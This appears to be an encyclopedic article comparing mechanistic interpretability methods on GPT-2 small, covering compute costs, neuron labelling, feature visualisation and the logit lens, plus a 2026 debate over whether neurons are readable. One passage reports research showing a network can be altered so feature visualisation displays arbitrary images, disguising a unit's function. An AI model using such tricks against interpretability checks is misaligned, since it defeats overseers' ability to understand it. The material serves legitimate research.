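# Mechanistic interpretability methods compared by scope and computational cost

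## Levels of description and units of cost

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying the network's internal parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training determines the computation, which is encoded in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers called parameters or weights. Testing a network from outside cannot fully reveal this computation, because two networks can give the same answers on a test through different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this as one reason to look inside networks in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

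Researchers were doing mechanistic interpretability before it had that name. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image-recognition network and found that early layers detected edges and later layers detected more complex patterns. Soon afterwards other groups found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 many researchers trained small classifiers on networks' internal states to see what information those states held. In 2020 Olah and colleagues began to describe networks as circuits of understandable parts, and these separate lines of work gradually came to be called mechanistic interpretability.

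Current methods differ greatly in what they can establish and in the resources they require. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic methods take computation and researcher time, make experiments more complex and slow iteration, so they treat these methods as a complement to less demanding tests of behaviour. A fair comparison requires the same model, input and units for every method.

### One prompt through a small transformer

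The shared model here is GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. The shared input is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

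A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). The prompt is 14 tokens long, including the comma. Researchers often add a special start token at the front, which makes it 15. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with a start token, but the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability experiments, recommends adding one because the model processes the first token oddly and the extra token often makes its behaviour more stable.

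For each token the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A block takes the residual stream as its input, computes an update and adds the update back. After $\ell$ layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

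$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the updates from layer $k$. Transformers appeal to interpretability researchers in large part because this sum lets them ask what each of the 24 blocks contributed to the final vector. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. For a fixed input, the rescaling acts roughly as a constant factor, so the sum still holds approximately.

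An attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

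In GPT-2 small, each query and key has length $d_{\text{head}} = 64$. The head averages the values using these weights, transforms the average, and adds the result to the stream. Only heads move information between positions, so any information about Mary in the vector at the final "to" must have come through a head.

An MLP block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers in $h$ to 3,072, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072, and $W_2$ reduces the result to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons, so the 12 layers have 36,864 neurons in total. The dimensions come from Hugging Face's configuration pages and Modular's *Step 01*.

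After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at each position into one score for every vocabulary entry. Such a score is a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The usual measure of success on this prompt is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the last position:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

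A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". "John" is a useful wrong answer because it is also a name and also appears in the prompt, so a component that raises the scores of all names equally does not change the difference. However, the difference does not measure changes in the rest of the vocabulary, so an intervention that moves probability from both names in equal proportion to "them" does not change it either. TransformerLens runs the same test on a near-identical sentence and finds "Mary" clearly ahead, but notes that a careful researcher would average over many prompts.

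### Neurons, circuits and algorithms

Somvanshi and colleagues, in a 2026 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, sort the field's explanations into three levels: neurons, circuits and algorithms. According to AIT Lab's summary of the survey, work on local parts addresses the question "what activates?" and work on circuits addresses "which subgraph implements a subtask?" For algorithms, Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, frames the question as what precise algorithm connects the input to the behaviour.

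A researcher working at the neuron level might look for units that become active at the second "John". This level also includes directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of activations. A direction's strength on a given input is the projection $\phi^{\top}h$ of the activation vector $h$ onto it. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Studying either can show what is present at one place in the network, but not what later layers do with it. Individual neurons inside an MLP block are arguably natural units, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such operation. One could rotate its 768 axes and adjust the weights to get the same model, so its individual coordinates aren't special and researchers look for directions instead.

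Even in the MLP blocks, neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a neuron's activation should also affect behaviour connected with each concept. Researchers still dispute how polysemantic neurons are.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores far more features (properties of the input that it represents internally) than it has dimensions. At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Storing the extra features makes them interfere with one another. In two dimensions, for example, three feature directions can be 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1 and projecting onto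 each of the others gives −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. When two features are present together, however, each projection gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only for features that rarely occur together. It also produces polysemantic neurons, because with three directions and two axes, at least one axis must respond to more than one feature.

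Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Researchers have also found features that occupy curved or multidimensional structures, so not every feature has to be a direction.

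A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, or learned features, and its edges are the paths along which information flows between them. For the running prompt, finding the circuit means identifying which of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks produce the preference for Mary, and through which connections. Researchers have traced a circuit of interacting attention heads for this task. The scope of a circuit claim depends on the inputs used to establish it. Some studies look for a set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset of prompts, while others trace the computation behind one answer to one prompt, which is weaker evidence about the model in general.

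An algorithm describes what the circuit computes without mentioning particular heads. For the running prompt, one candidate is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the circuit from interpreting it, first identifying a minimal responsible subgraph and then assigning an interpretation to its parts. Studies cited by Hu, Jiang and colleagues in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) support this separation, because the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. Hu and colleagues also warn against assuming that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level the chosen method returns a result.

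### Observing and intervening

At any of these levels, a researcher can record activations or change them. Recording takes an ordinary run of the model. To intervene, the researcher changes an internal value partway through a run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the output with that of the unaltered run. The researcher may replace a component's output with an uninformative value (ablation) or with the value from a run on a different prompt (patching).

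Recorded activations alone cannot show that a model uses the information in them. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on the residual stream at the last token of many sentences, and it distinguishes past tense from present with 99% accuracy. Tense is then available at that position. But the correct name is Mary after both "John gives a drink to" and "John gave a drink to", so the model doesn't need tense to choose between the names, and the classifier would score 99% whether or not the model used tense to make that choice. To find out, the researcher has to change only the tense information in the stream and see whether the logit difference changes.

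This happens in real models. Hu and colleagues cite Ravichander et al. (2021), who found that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, and Elazar et al. (2021), who found that a classifier's accuracy on a property does not necessarily show how much that property matters to the model's behaviour. The difference between detecting a property and showing that the model uses it matters most when the stakes are high, for instance when a classifier appears to detect deception.

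Intervention also has a limit. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference, the head matters on that prompt, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same drop. The head might carry Mary's name to the last position, suppress John's, or supply something that a later head needs, and a single before-and-after comparison of the output is seldom enough to tell which. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They propose stating the supposed operation in advance and using it to predict which downstream quantities the intervention should change, where, and which it should leave unchanged.

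### Units of cost

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the model on an input. For a model with $N$ parameters it takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, because each weight enters into one multiplication and one addition. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters by the count that Mintlify gives, so the 15-token prompt costs

$$2 \times 124{,}000{,}000 \times 15 \approx 3.7 \text{ billion operations.}$$

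The rule leaves out the compute used to compare queries with keys and average values, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. This adds about 0.2% at 15 tokens and would add about 15% at the model's maximum of 1,024 tokens.

Parameter counts for this model vary. TransformerLens lists GPT-2 small at 80 million parameters, probably because it leaves out the embeddings. The 12 layers hold about 85 million parameters, and the token embeddings hold another 39 million. The larger count, which includes the embeddings, is the right one for estimating the compute a pass takes. Looking up an input embedding takes almost no compute, but GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its output, as McCormick (2025) notes, and there the model multiplies by all of them.

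By current standards, 3.7 billion operations is very little computation. A demonstration page from the University of Virginia runs GPT-2 in an ordinary web browser. It displays attention weights, which come from a single pass, and estimates a token's causal contribution by running the model again with that token masked.

A method requires a lot of computation when it needs many passes. Testing each of the 144 heads with its own intervention takes 144 passes, or about 540 billion operations. Testing each of the 36,864 neurons the same way takes about 137 trillion operations, and testing each neuron separately at each of the 15 positions takes 2 quadrillion. All of these are feasible on GPT-2 small. On a model with 100 billion parameters, each pass takes about 800 times as many operations, and there are far more components to test.

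A backward pass computes gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. It takes about 7.4 billion operations on the running prompt, roughly twice as many as a forward pass, because it computes two gradients at each weight matrix, one for the activations and one for the weights. Researchers who need only the activation gradients can skip about half of these operations. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component, whereas direct intervention needs a separate run for each.

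Some methods train an extra model on the original model's activations. Training takes about six operations per parameter of the extra model per example, two for the forward pass and four for the backward, and the researcher must also run the original model to collect the examples. The relative size of these two computations varies widely. Training a linear classifier with 768 weights once on each of 10,000 activation vectors takes 46 million operations, about 1% of a single pass on the running prompt. Collecting those vectors from 10,000 prompts of the same length takes 37 trillion. Training an extra model with 40 million weights on a billion vectors would take about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly as many as running GPT-2 small to collect the vectors.

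Storage grows with the number of tokens and the number of places the researcher records. All the neuron activations on the running prompt fill 2.2 megabytes at four bytes per number. The residual stream after one layer, saved for a billion tokens, fills about 3 terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing activations by recomputing them whenever they need them, but this requires additional forward passes.

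Labeling is measured by the number of examples, but the effort each example takes depends on the concept. For indirect object identification, a program can produce labeled examples automatically by filling a sentence template with names, because the template determines the right answer. For a concept such as dishonesty, someone has to judge each case or design situations in which the answer is clear. Methods that learn features without labels avoid this work at the start, but someone must later work out what the features mean.

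The effort that work takes, like that of interpretation generally, is the hardest to quantify. Kendiukhov describes circuit discovery as a labour-intensive combination of causal experiments and painstaking manual analysis of weights and activations. Software now proposes candidate circuits, and language models write descriptions of features, but Barez and colleagues still consider human judgement essential. Human work is best counted in hours, while an AI agent's work can be converted into operations by the same $2N$ rule. Even research on a small model can take a lot of compute. An agent with 100 billion active parameters that processes 100,000 tokens while studying GPT-2 small uses about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, enough for more than 5 million passes of GPT-2 small on the running prompt.

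## Top-activating examples and feature visualisation

The least demanding way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This requires only a large collection of ordinary inputs, called a corpus, and someone to read the results. The inputs don't need labels, and the model stays unchanged.

### Collecting the examples

For GPT-2 small, the researcher runs the model once over a text corpus. At every token, the 12 MLP blocks already compute the activations of all 36,864 neurons to produce the model's output. As the model runs, a program records, for instance, each neuron's 20 highest activations so far and the text around each. A person then reads a neuron's 20 excerpts and writes a label, such as "second mention of a name" for a neuron that is active at the second "John" in the running prompt.

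One run over the corpus therefore serves every neuron. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such examples for many models, has an entry for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, that draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens. (The entry is for a unit that a second network learned from Qwen's activations, but the collection works the same way for neurons.) On GPT-2 small, a corpus of that size takes

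$$2 \times 124{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations,}$$

or about 140,000 times as many as the running prompt. Saving every neuron activation would fill about 309 gigabytes. The short lists, without the text, fill a few megabytes.

Reading cannot be made more efficient in this way, because each neuron needs its own label. Early studies of individual neurons were largely manual, as Barez and colleagues note, and covered only a few. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to label the neurons in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 307,200 neurons and would take more than eight times as long.

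### Automated labels

In 2023 OpenAI researchers gave both the reading and the checking to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, showed GPT-4 a few excerpts that strongly activated a neuron of GPT-2 XL, with the activation at each token rescaled to a number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 received only that description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers called this step simulation, and they scored each description by the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the actual ones $a_t$:

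$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity. The square of the score is the share of the variation in that activity that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

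The researchers tested each description on an equal mix of strongly activating and randomly chosen excerpts, and 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. When they used only random excerpts, 732 neurons (0.2%) did. A neuron with a low score may still be easy to interpret, because GPT-4 may have described a simple pattern badly or simulated the neuron badly from a good description.

A description can also score highly while missing some of a neuron's activity, because large activations dominate the correlation. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The description misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active but still scores 0.97. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions that OpenAI's method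 rated most highly. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Labelling has since become cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model with a 2025 list price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, generated the label on Neuronpedia's Qwen3-32B entry. At 3,000 tokens of examples and a 50-token label per neuron, labelling all of GPT-2 small would cost about $12. Checking the labels by simulation on ten excerpts per neuron, each in its own 2,000-token prompt, would add about $74 for the input alone. For Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons, the same assumptions give about $520 for labels and $3,300 for simulation input.

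Even at these prices, the labelling model does most of the computation. Google has not published Flash-Lite's size, but a model with 10 billion active parameters would need about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations to label GPT-2 small, about 4,000 times as many as the run over the corpus.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Twenty examples are a tiny and unusual sample of a neuron's activity. If a neuron is active on 5% of the 2.1 million tokens, the list covers 0.02% of its roughly 105,000 activations. The neuron might respond to repeated names at the top of its range and to any capitalised word in the middle, but the list would show only the names. Moderate activations can also affect the model a great deal, because each activation adds to the residual stream in proportion to its size, and 100,000 moderate activations may together have a larger effect than 20 extreme ones.

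OpenAI's own figures point to this problem, since the share of neurons above the threshold fell from 1.7% to 0.2% when the strongest excerpts were excluded. Part of that fall may have occurred because a rarely active neuron stays near zero through most random excerpts, which leaves the simulator almost no variation to predict.

The choice of corpus can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took several collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books, and read the sentences in each that most strongly activated a given neuron. The top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but those from another collection shared a different and equally obvious one. A researcher who had used only one corpus would have given the neuron a confident but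 wrong label. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, had the same problem.

The paper attributes the illusion partly to common text collections, each of which covers a small part of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, so the most extreme sentences in a corpus along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction.

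Reading examples from across the activation range helps with the first of these difficulties, the unusual sample. The researcher divides the range from zero to the maximum into, for example, ten intervals, draws a few random cases from each, and checks where the label still fits. The program can collect these samples during the same run over the corpus, so almost all the extra work is reading. Five cases from each of ten intervals make 50 excerpts per neuron instead of 20. If the label fits only in the top interval, it should be worded to cover only the neuron's strongest activations. The researcher still can't learn from one corpus what a neuron does on text that the corpus lacks, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets.

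Readers may also lack the concept needed to recognise what the examples have in common. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who has studied little thermodynamics could look at a few examples and conclude that the direction has no particular meaning.

### Computing an input from scratch

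Feature visualisation does without the corpus. The researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the input until the neuron becomes very active. The technique grew up with image models, whose inputs are grids of pixel values that can change by any small amount. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) brought its main variants together in *Feature Visualization*. The aim is to find the image

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \left[a_i(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

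where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The method is gradient ascent. A forward pass gives the activation, a backward pass gives the effect that a small change in each pixel would have on it, and every pixel then moves a small step in the favourable direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \left[a_i(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\right]$$

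Here $\eta$ is the step size. The gradients change the input while the weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training.

Without a penalty, the process usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognisable. Researchers reduce this noise with several techniques called regularisers. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses the noise directly. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step removes patterns that work only in one exact position. Some researchers confine the search to images that a separate image-generating model can produce. The results look much more natural, but it is harder to tell which parts reflect the neuron and which reflect the generator.

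Lucid, the software that accompanied the 2017 work, takes 512 steps by default. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and since the weights do not change, the two passes take about the same amount of computation. Visualising a single neuron therefore takes the equivalent of about 1,000 forward passes. InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, needs about 3 billion operations per image, so each neuron takes about $3 \times 10^{12}$ operations. Running InceptionV1 over all 1.28 million training images of the ImageNet collection takes about $3.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations and yields top-activating examples for every neuron at once. Feature visualisation therefore requires more computation than collecting top-activating examples when it covers more than roughly 1,250 neurons.

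Feature visualisation is harder for text than for images because tokens are discrete. Gradient ascent can't move gradually from "Mary" to "John", and there are about $3 \times 10^{70}$ possible sequences of 15 GPT-2 tokens, too many to test one by one. A researcher can run gradient ascent on the continuous embeddings instead, but the resulting vectors generally match no token. Replacing each vector with its nearest token often loses the high activation.

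A workable alternative uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the present token and $e_{\text{new}}$ that of a candidate, the swap changes the activation $a_i$ by roughly $(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^{\top}\nabla_e a_i$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position, about 750,000 swaps on a 15-token prompt. The estimate is rough because a swap makes a large change to the embedding, so the program runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the best. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adds a second objective that favours fluent text, since the search otherwise tends to produce gibberish.

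With 300 rounds and 256 candidates per round, the search takes about $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations for one GPT-2 small neuron, more than half of what the corpus run takes for all 36,864 neurons. But it can find text that activates the neuron but does not occur in the corpus.

### Tests with human subjects

A visualisation is useful only if people learn something true about the unit from it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, either synthetic images from feature visualisation or natural photographs that strongly activated the unit. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.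 They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The advantage of photographs held for experts and lay people.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that optimised images had no clear advantage over photographs in helping people judge what drives a unit's activation. Defenders of feature visualisation could expect an advantage on this task, because an optimised image should contain only what drives the activation, whereas a neuron whose top photographs all contain dogs might respond to the dog, the grass or the collar. Participants judged which of two square patches of a photograph would change the unit's activation more if it were covered. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with optimised images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs and other simple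 alternatives. The margins of error were 3 or 4 points.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give a more serious reason to doubt feature visualisation. They added small circuits to an image network that made feature visualisation produce arbitrary pictures without changing the network's behaviour on natural photographs. This is possible because the optimisation passes through images unlike any photograph, which a network can process differently. An adversary could use this to disguise a unit's function. The paper also reports evidence that unmanipulated networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. A visualisation may therefore reveal little about how a neuron behaves on natural images.

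For most purposes, top-activating examples take less compute and are more informative than feature visualisation. Feature visualisation is still useful for finding ideas that researchers would not get from a corpus, provided they then check those ideas on natural inputs.

### The case that most neurons are readable

For several years, the main objection to interpreting neurons one at a time was about the neurons themselves more than the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 study and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

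His best-known example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, because its strongest examples included both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases support the V-shape explanation because a label of "cats and cars" would not have predicted any of them.

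Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and then acquires related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would take the neuron for a random mixture. In another model, he found a neuron that was active on "pr" and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable strings. When he decoded the addresses, he found more "pr" words. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as now thinking of neurons less as nouns and "more as control flow", units that let some information through and block other information.

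He therefore rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. He attributes them to architectural problems that overloaded the network's later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look even harder to interpret. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100% are easy to interpret in a network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

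Earlier tests with human subjects were less favourable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image networks by having people choose between two photographs, and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Both findings can be true, because Cammarata's percentage applies to the last layer of one modified network, and the nine networks differed in many ways at once. But the 2023 study used a fixed task with right and wrong answers, which is a stricter standard than "easily interpretable".

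### What the percentages measure

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its unit is the neuron pole, meaning the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. Poles matter because Qwen3, like many recent models, uses gated neurons. Each one computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^{\top}h)\,(u^{\top}h)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are learned weight vectors and $h$ is the block's input. SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and roughly equals its input when that is large and positive. The first factor works as a gate. When it is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, and so can $a$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its output vector, so the two poles push the stream in opposite directions and may do quite different jobs. GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero and in effect have one pole.

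Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. These two audits and the 2023 audit that gave a figure of 1.7% counted different things, although news reports compare their results.

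| Audit | Units | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

With 500 random neurons, the sampling error on the 70% figure is only about 4 points either way, but the 2023 and 2026 figures measure different things. The 2023 figure measures how well GPT-4 could describe and then simulate a neuron, while the 2026 figures come from judging whether the neuron's activity has a common theme. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test because its description does not predict how strongly it responds. The Qwen figure also comes from a much larger model and counts poles. If 10% of poles lack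 a single main meaning, between 10 and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, and a neuron whose two poles each have one main meaning may still respond to two unrelated things. The newsletter thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, also rejects 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. A fair comparison would run the 2023 scoring on the same neurons with the new descriptions.

### Objections and later evidence

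Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He objects that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is probably the most important point in dispute, because a reader with enough imagination can find a common thread in almost any list. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and explains the pattern by supposing that all of them come from Italy. The example is meant to illustrate Cammarata's idea, but it illustrates Nanda's worry just as well. A label such as "made in Italy" is credible only if the neuron also responds to Italian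 goods outside the original list and does not respond to similar goods from elsewhere.

Nanda also doubts that anyone who understands part of what a neuron does could guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives a fanciful example that labelling neurons one by one would miss, in which a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a dangerous plan only when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

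OpenAI employees were much more enthusiastic, and one predicted that people may remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. However, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that unit 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape as a feature. He also argues that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should treat them as a group that the network represents as similar. This addresses the charge of arbitrary mixing but not Nanda's complaint about the definition, since meanings that are similar to the network may be entirely different to the person who has to predict its behaviour.

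Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a fuller technical case on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They look at the small circuit a neuron takes part in on a given input, and group these circuits into modes, so that a neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. They also compare neurons with random directions. This comparison is essential after the BERT illusion, because tidy descriptions of neurons mean little if random directions get equally tidy ones. They evaluate their descriptions with simulation, as OpenAI did in 2023, and with other tests such as detection and writing new inputs. One of their cases is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, which a short list of top examples could miss.

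Independent work supports part of Goodfire's position. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into more interpretable units. This weakens the case for training a second model before tracing a circuit. It does not show whether a person can interpret each neuron, because a basis can be sparse without being intelligible.

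Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than Cammarata's because it does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts at different times.

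Their work also shows a limit of every method in this section. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, raises the score of the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common as inputs, and the existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so a researcher who read only that description would have no reason to connect the neuron with the name. Finding the connection required looking at the neuron's output vector, and confirming that such a neuron matters requires switching it off.

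## Logit lens and other readings of intermediate layers

A neuron's output vector shows what that neuron adds to the residual stream, but the stream at any layer also holds the contributions of every earlier block. The logit lens translates this sum into vocabulary tokens by applying the unembedding matrix at intermediate layers.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. The researcher takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, and reads the result as a prediction of the next token. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, give the formula as

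$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions and equals (7, 1) after some layer. The vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "Mary", (1, 1) for "John" and (0, 2) for "them". Many recent models normalise a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, which here is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. (GPT-2 also subtracts the mean, which would make a two-dimensional example trivial.) The normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2), and the logits are 2.8, 1.6 and 0.4. After the softmax, the lens's top prediction is "Mary" at 71.8%, followed by "John" at 21.6% and "them" at 6.5%.

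In GPT-2 XL, readings from the earliest layers are often nonsense. Later layers give words of roughly the right kind, and the readings then converge on the final output. For example, where the original text continued "GPT-3, an" with "autoregressive", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive".

One forward pass produces all the states, and each reading adds one matrix product, which takes 77 million operations in GPT-2 small. The forward pass takes 3.7 billion operations. Reading the last position after each of the first 11 layers adds about 850 million, less than a quarter of that, but reading all 15 positions adds 12.7 billion. A researcher who wants only the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can instead use the difference between those two tokens' rows of $W_U$, which takes about 1,500 operations per reading.

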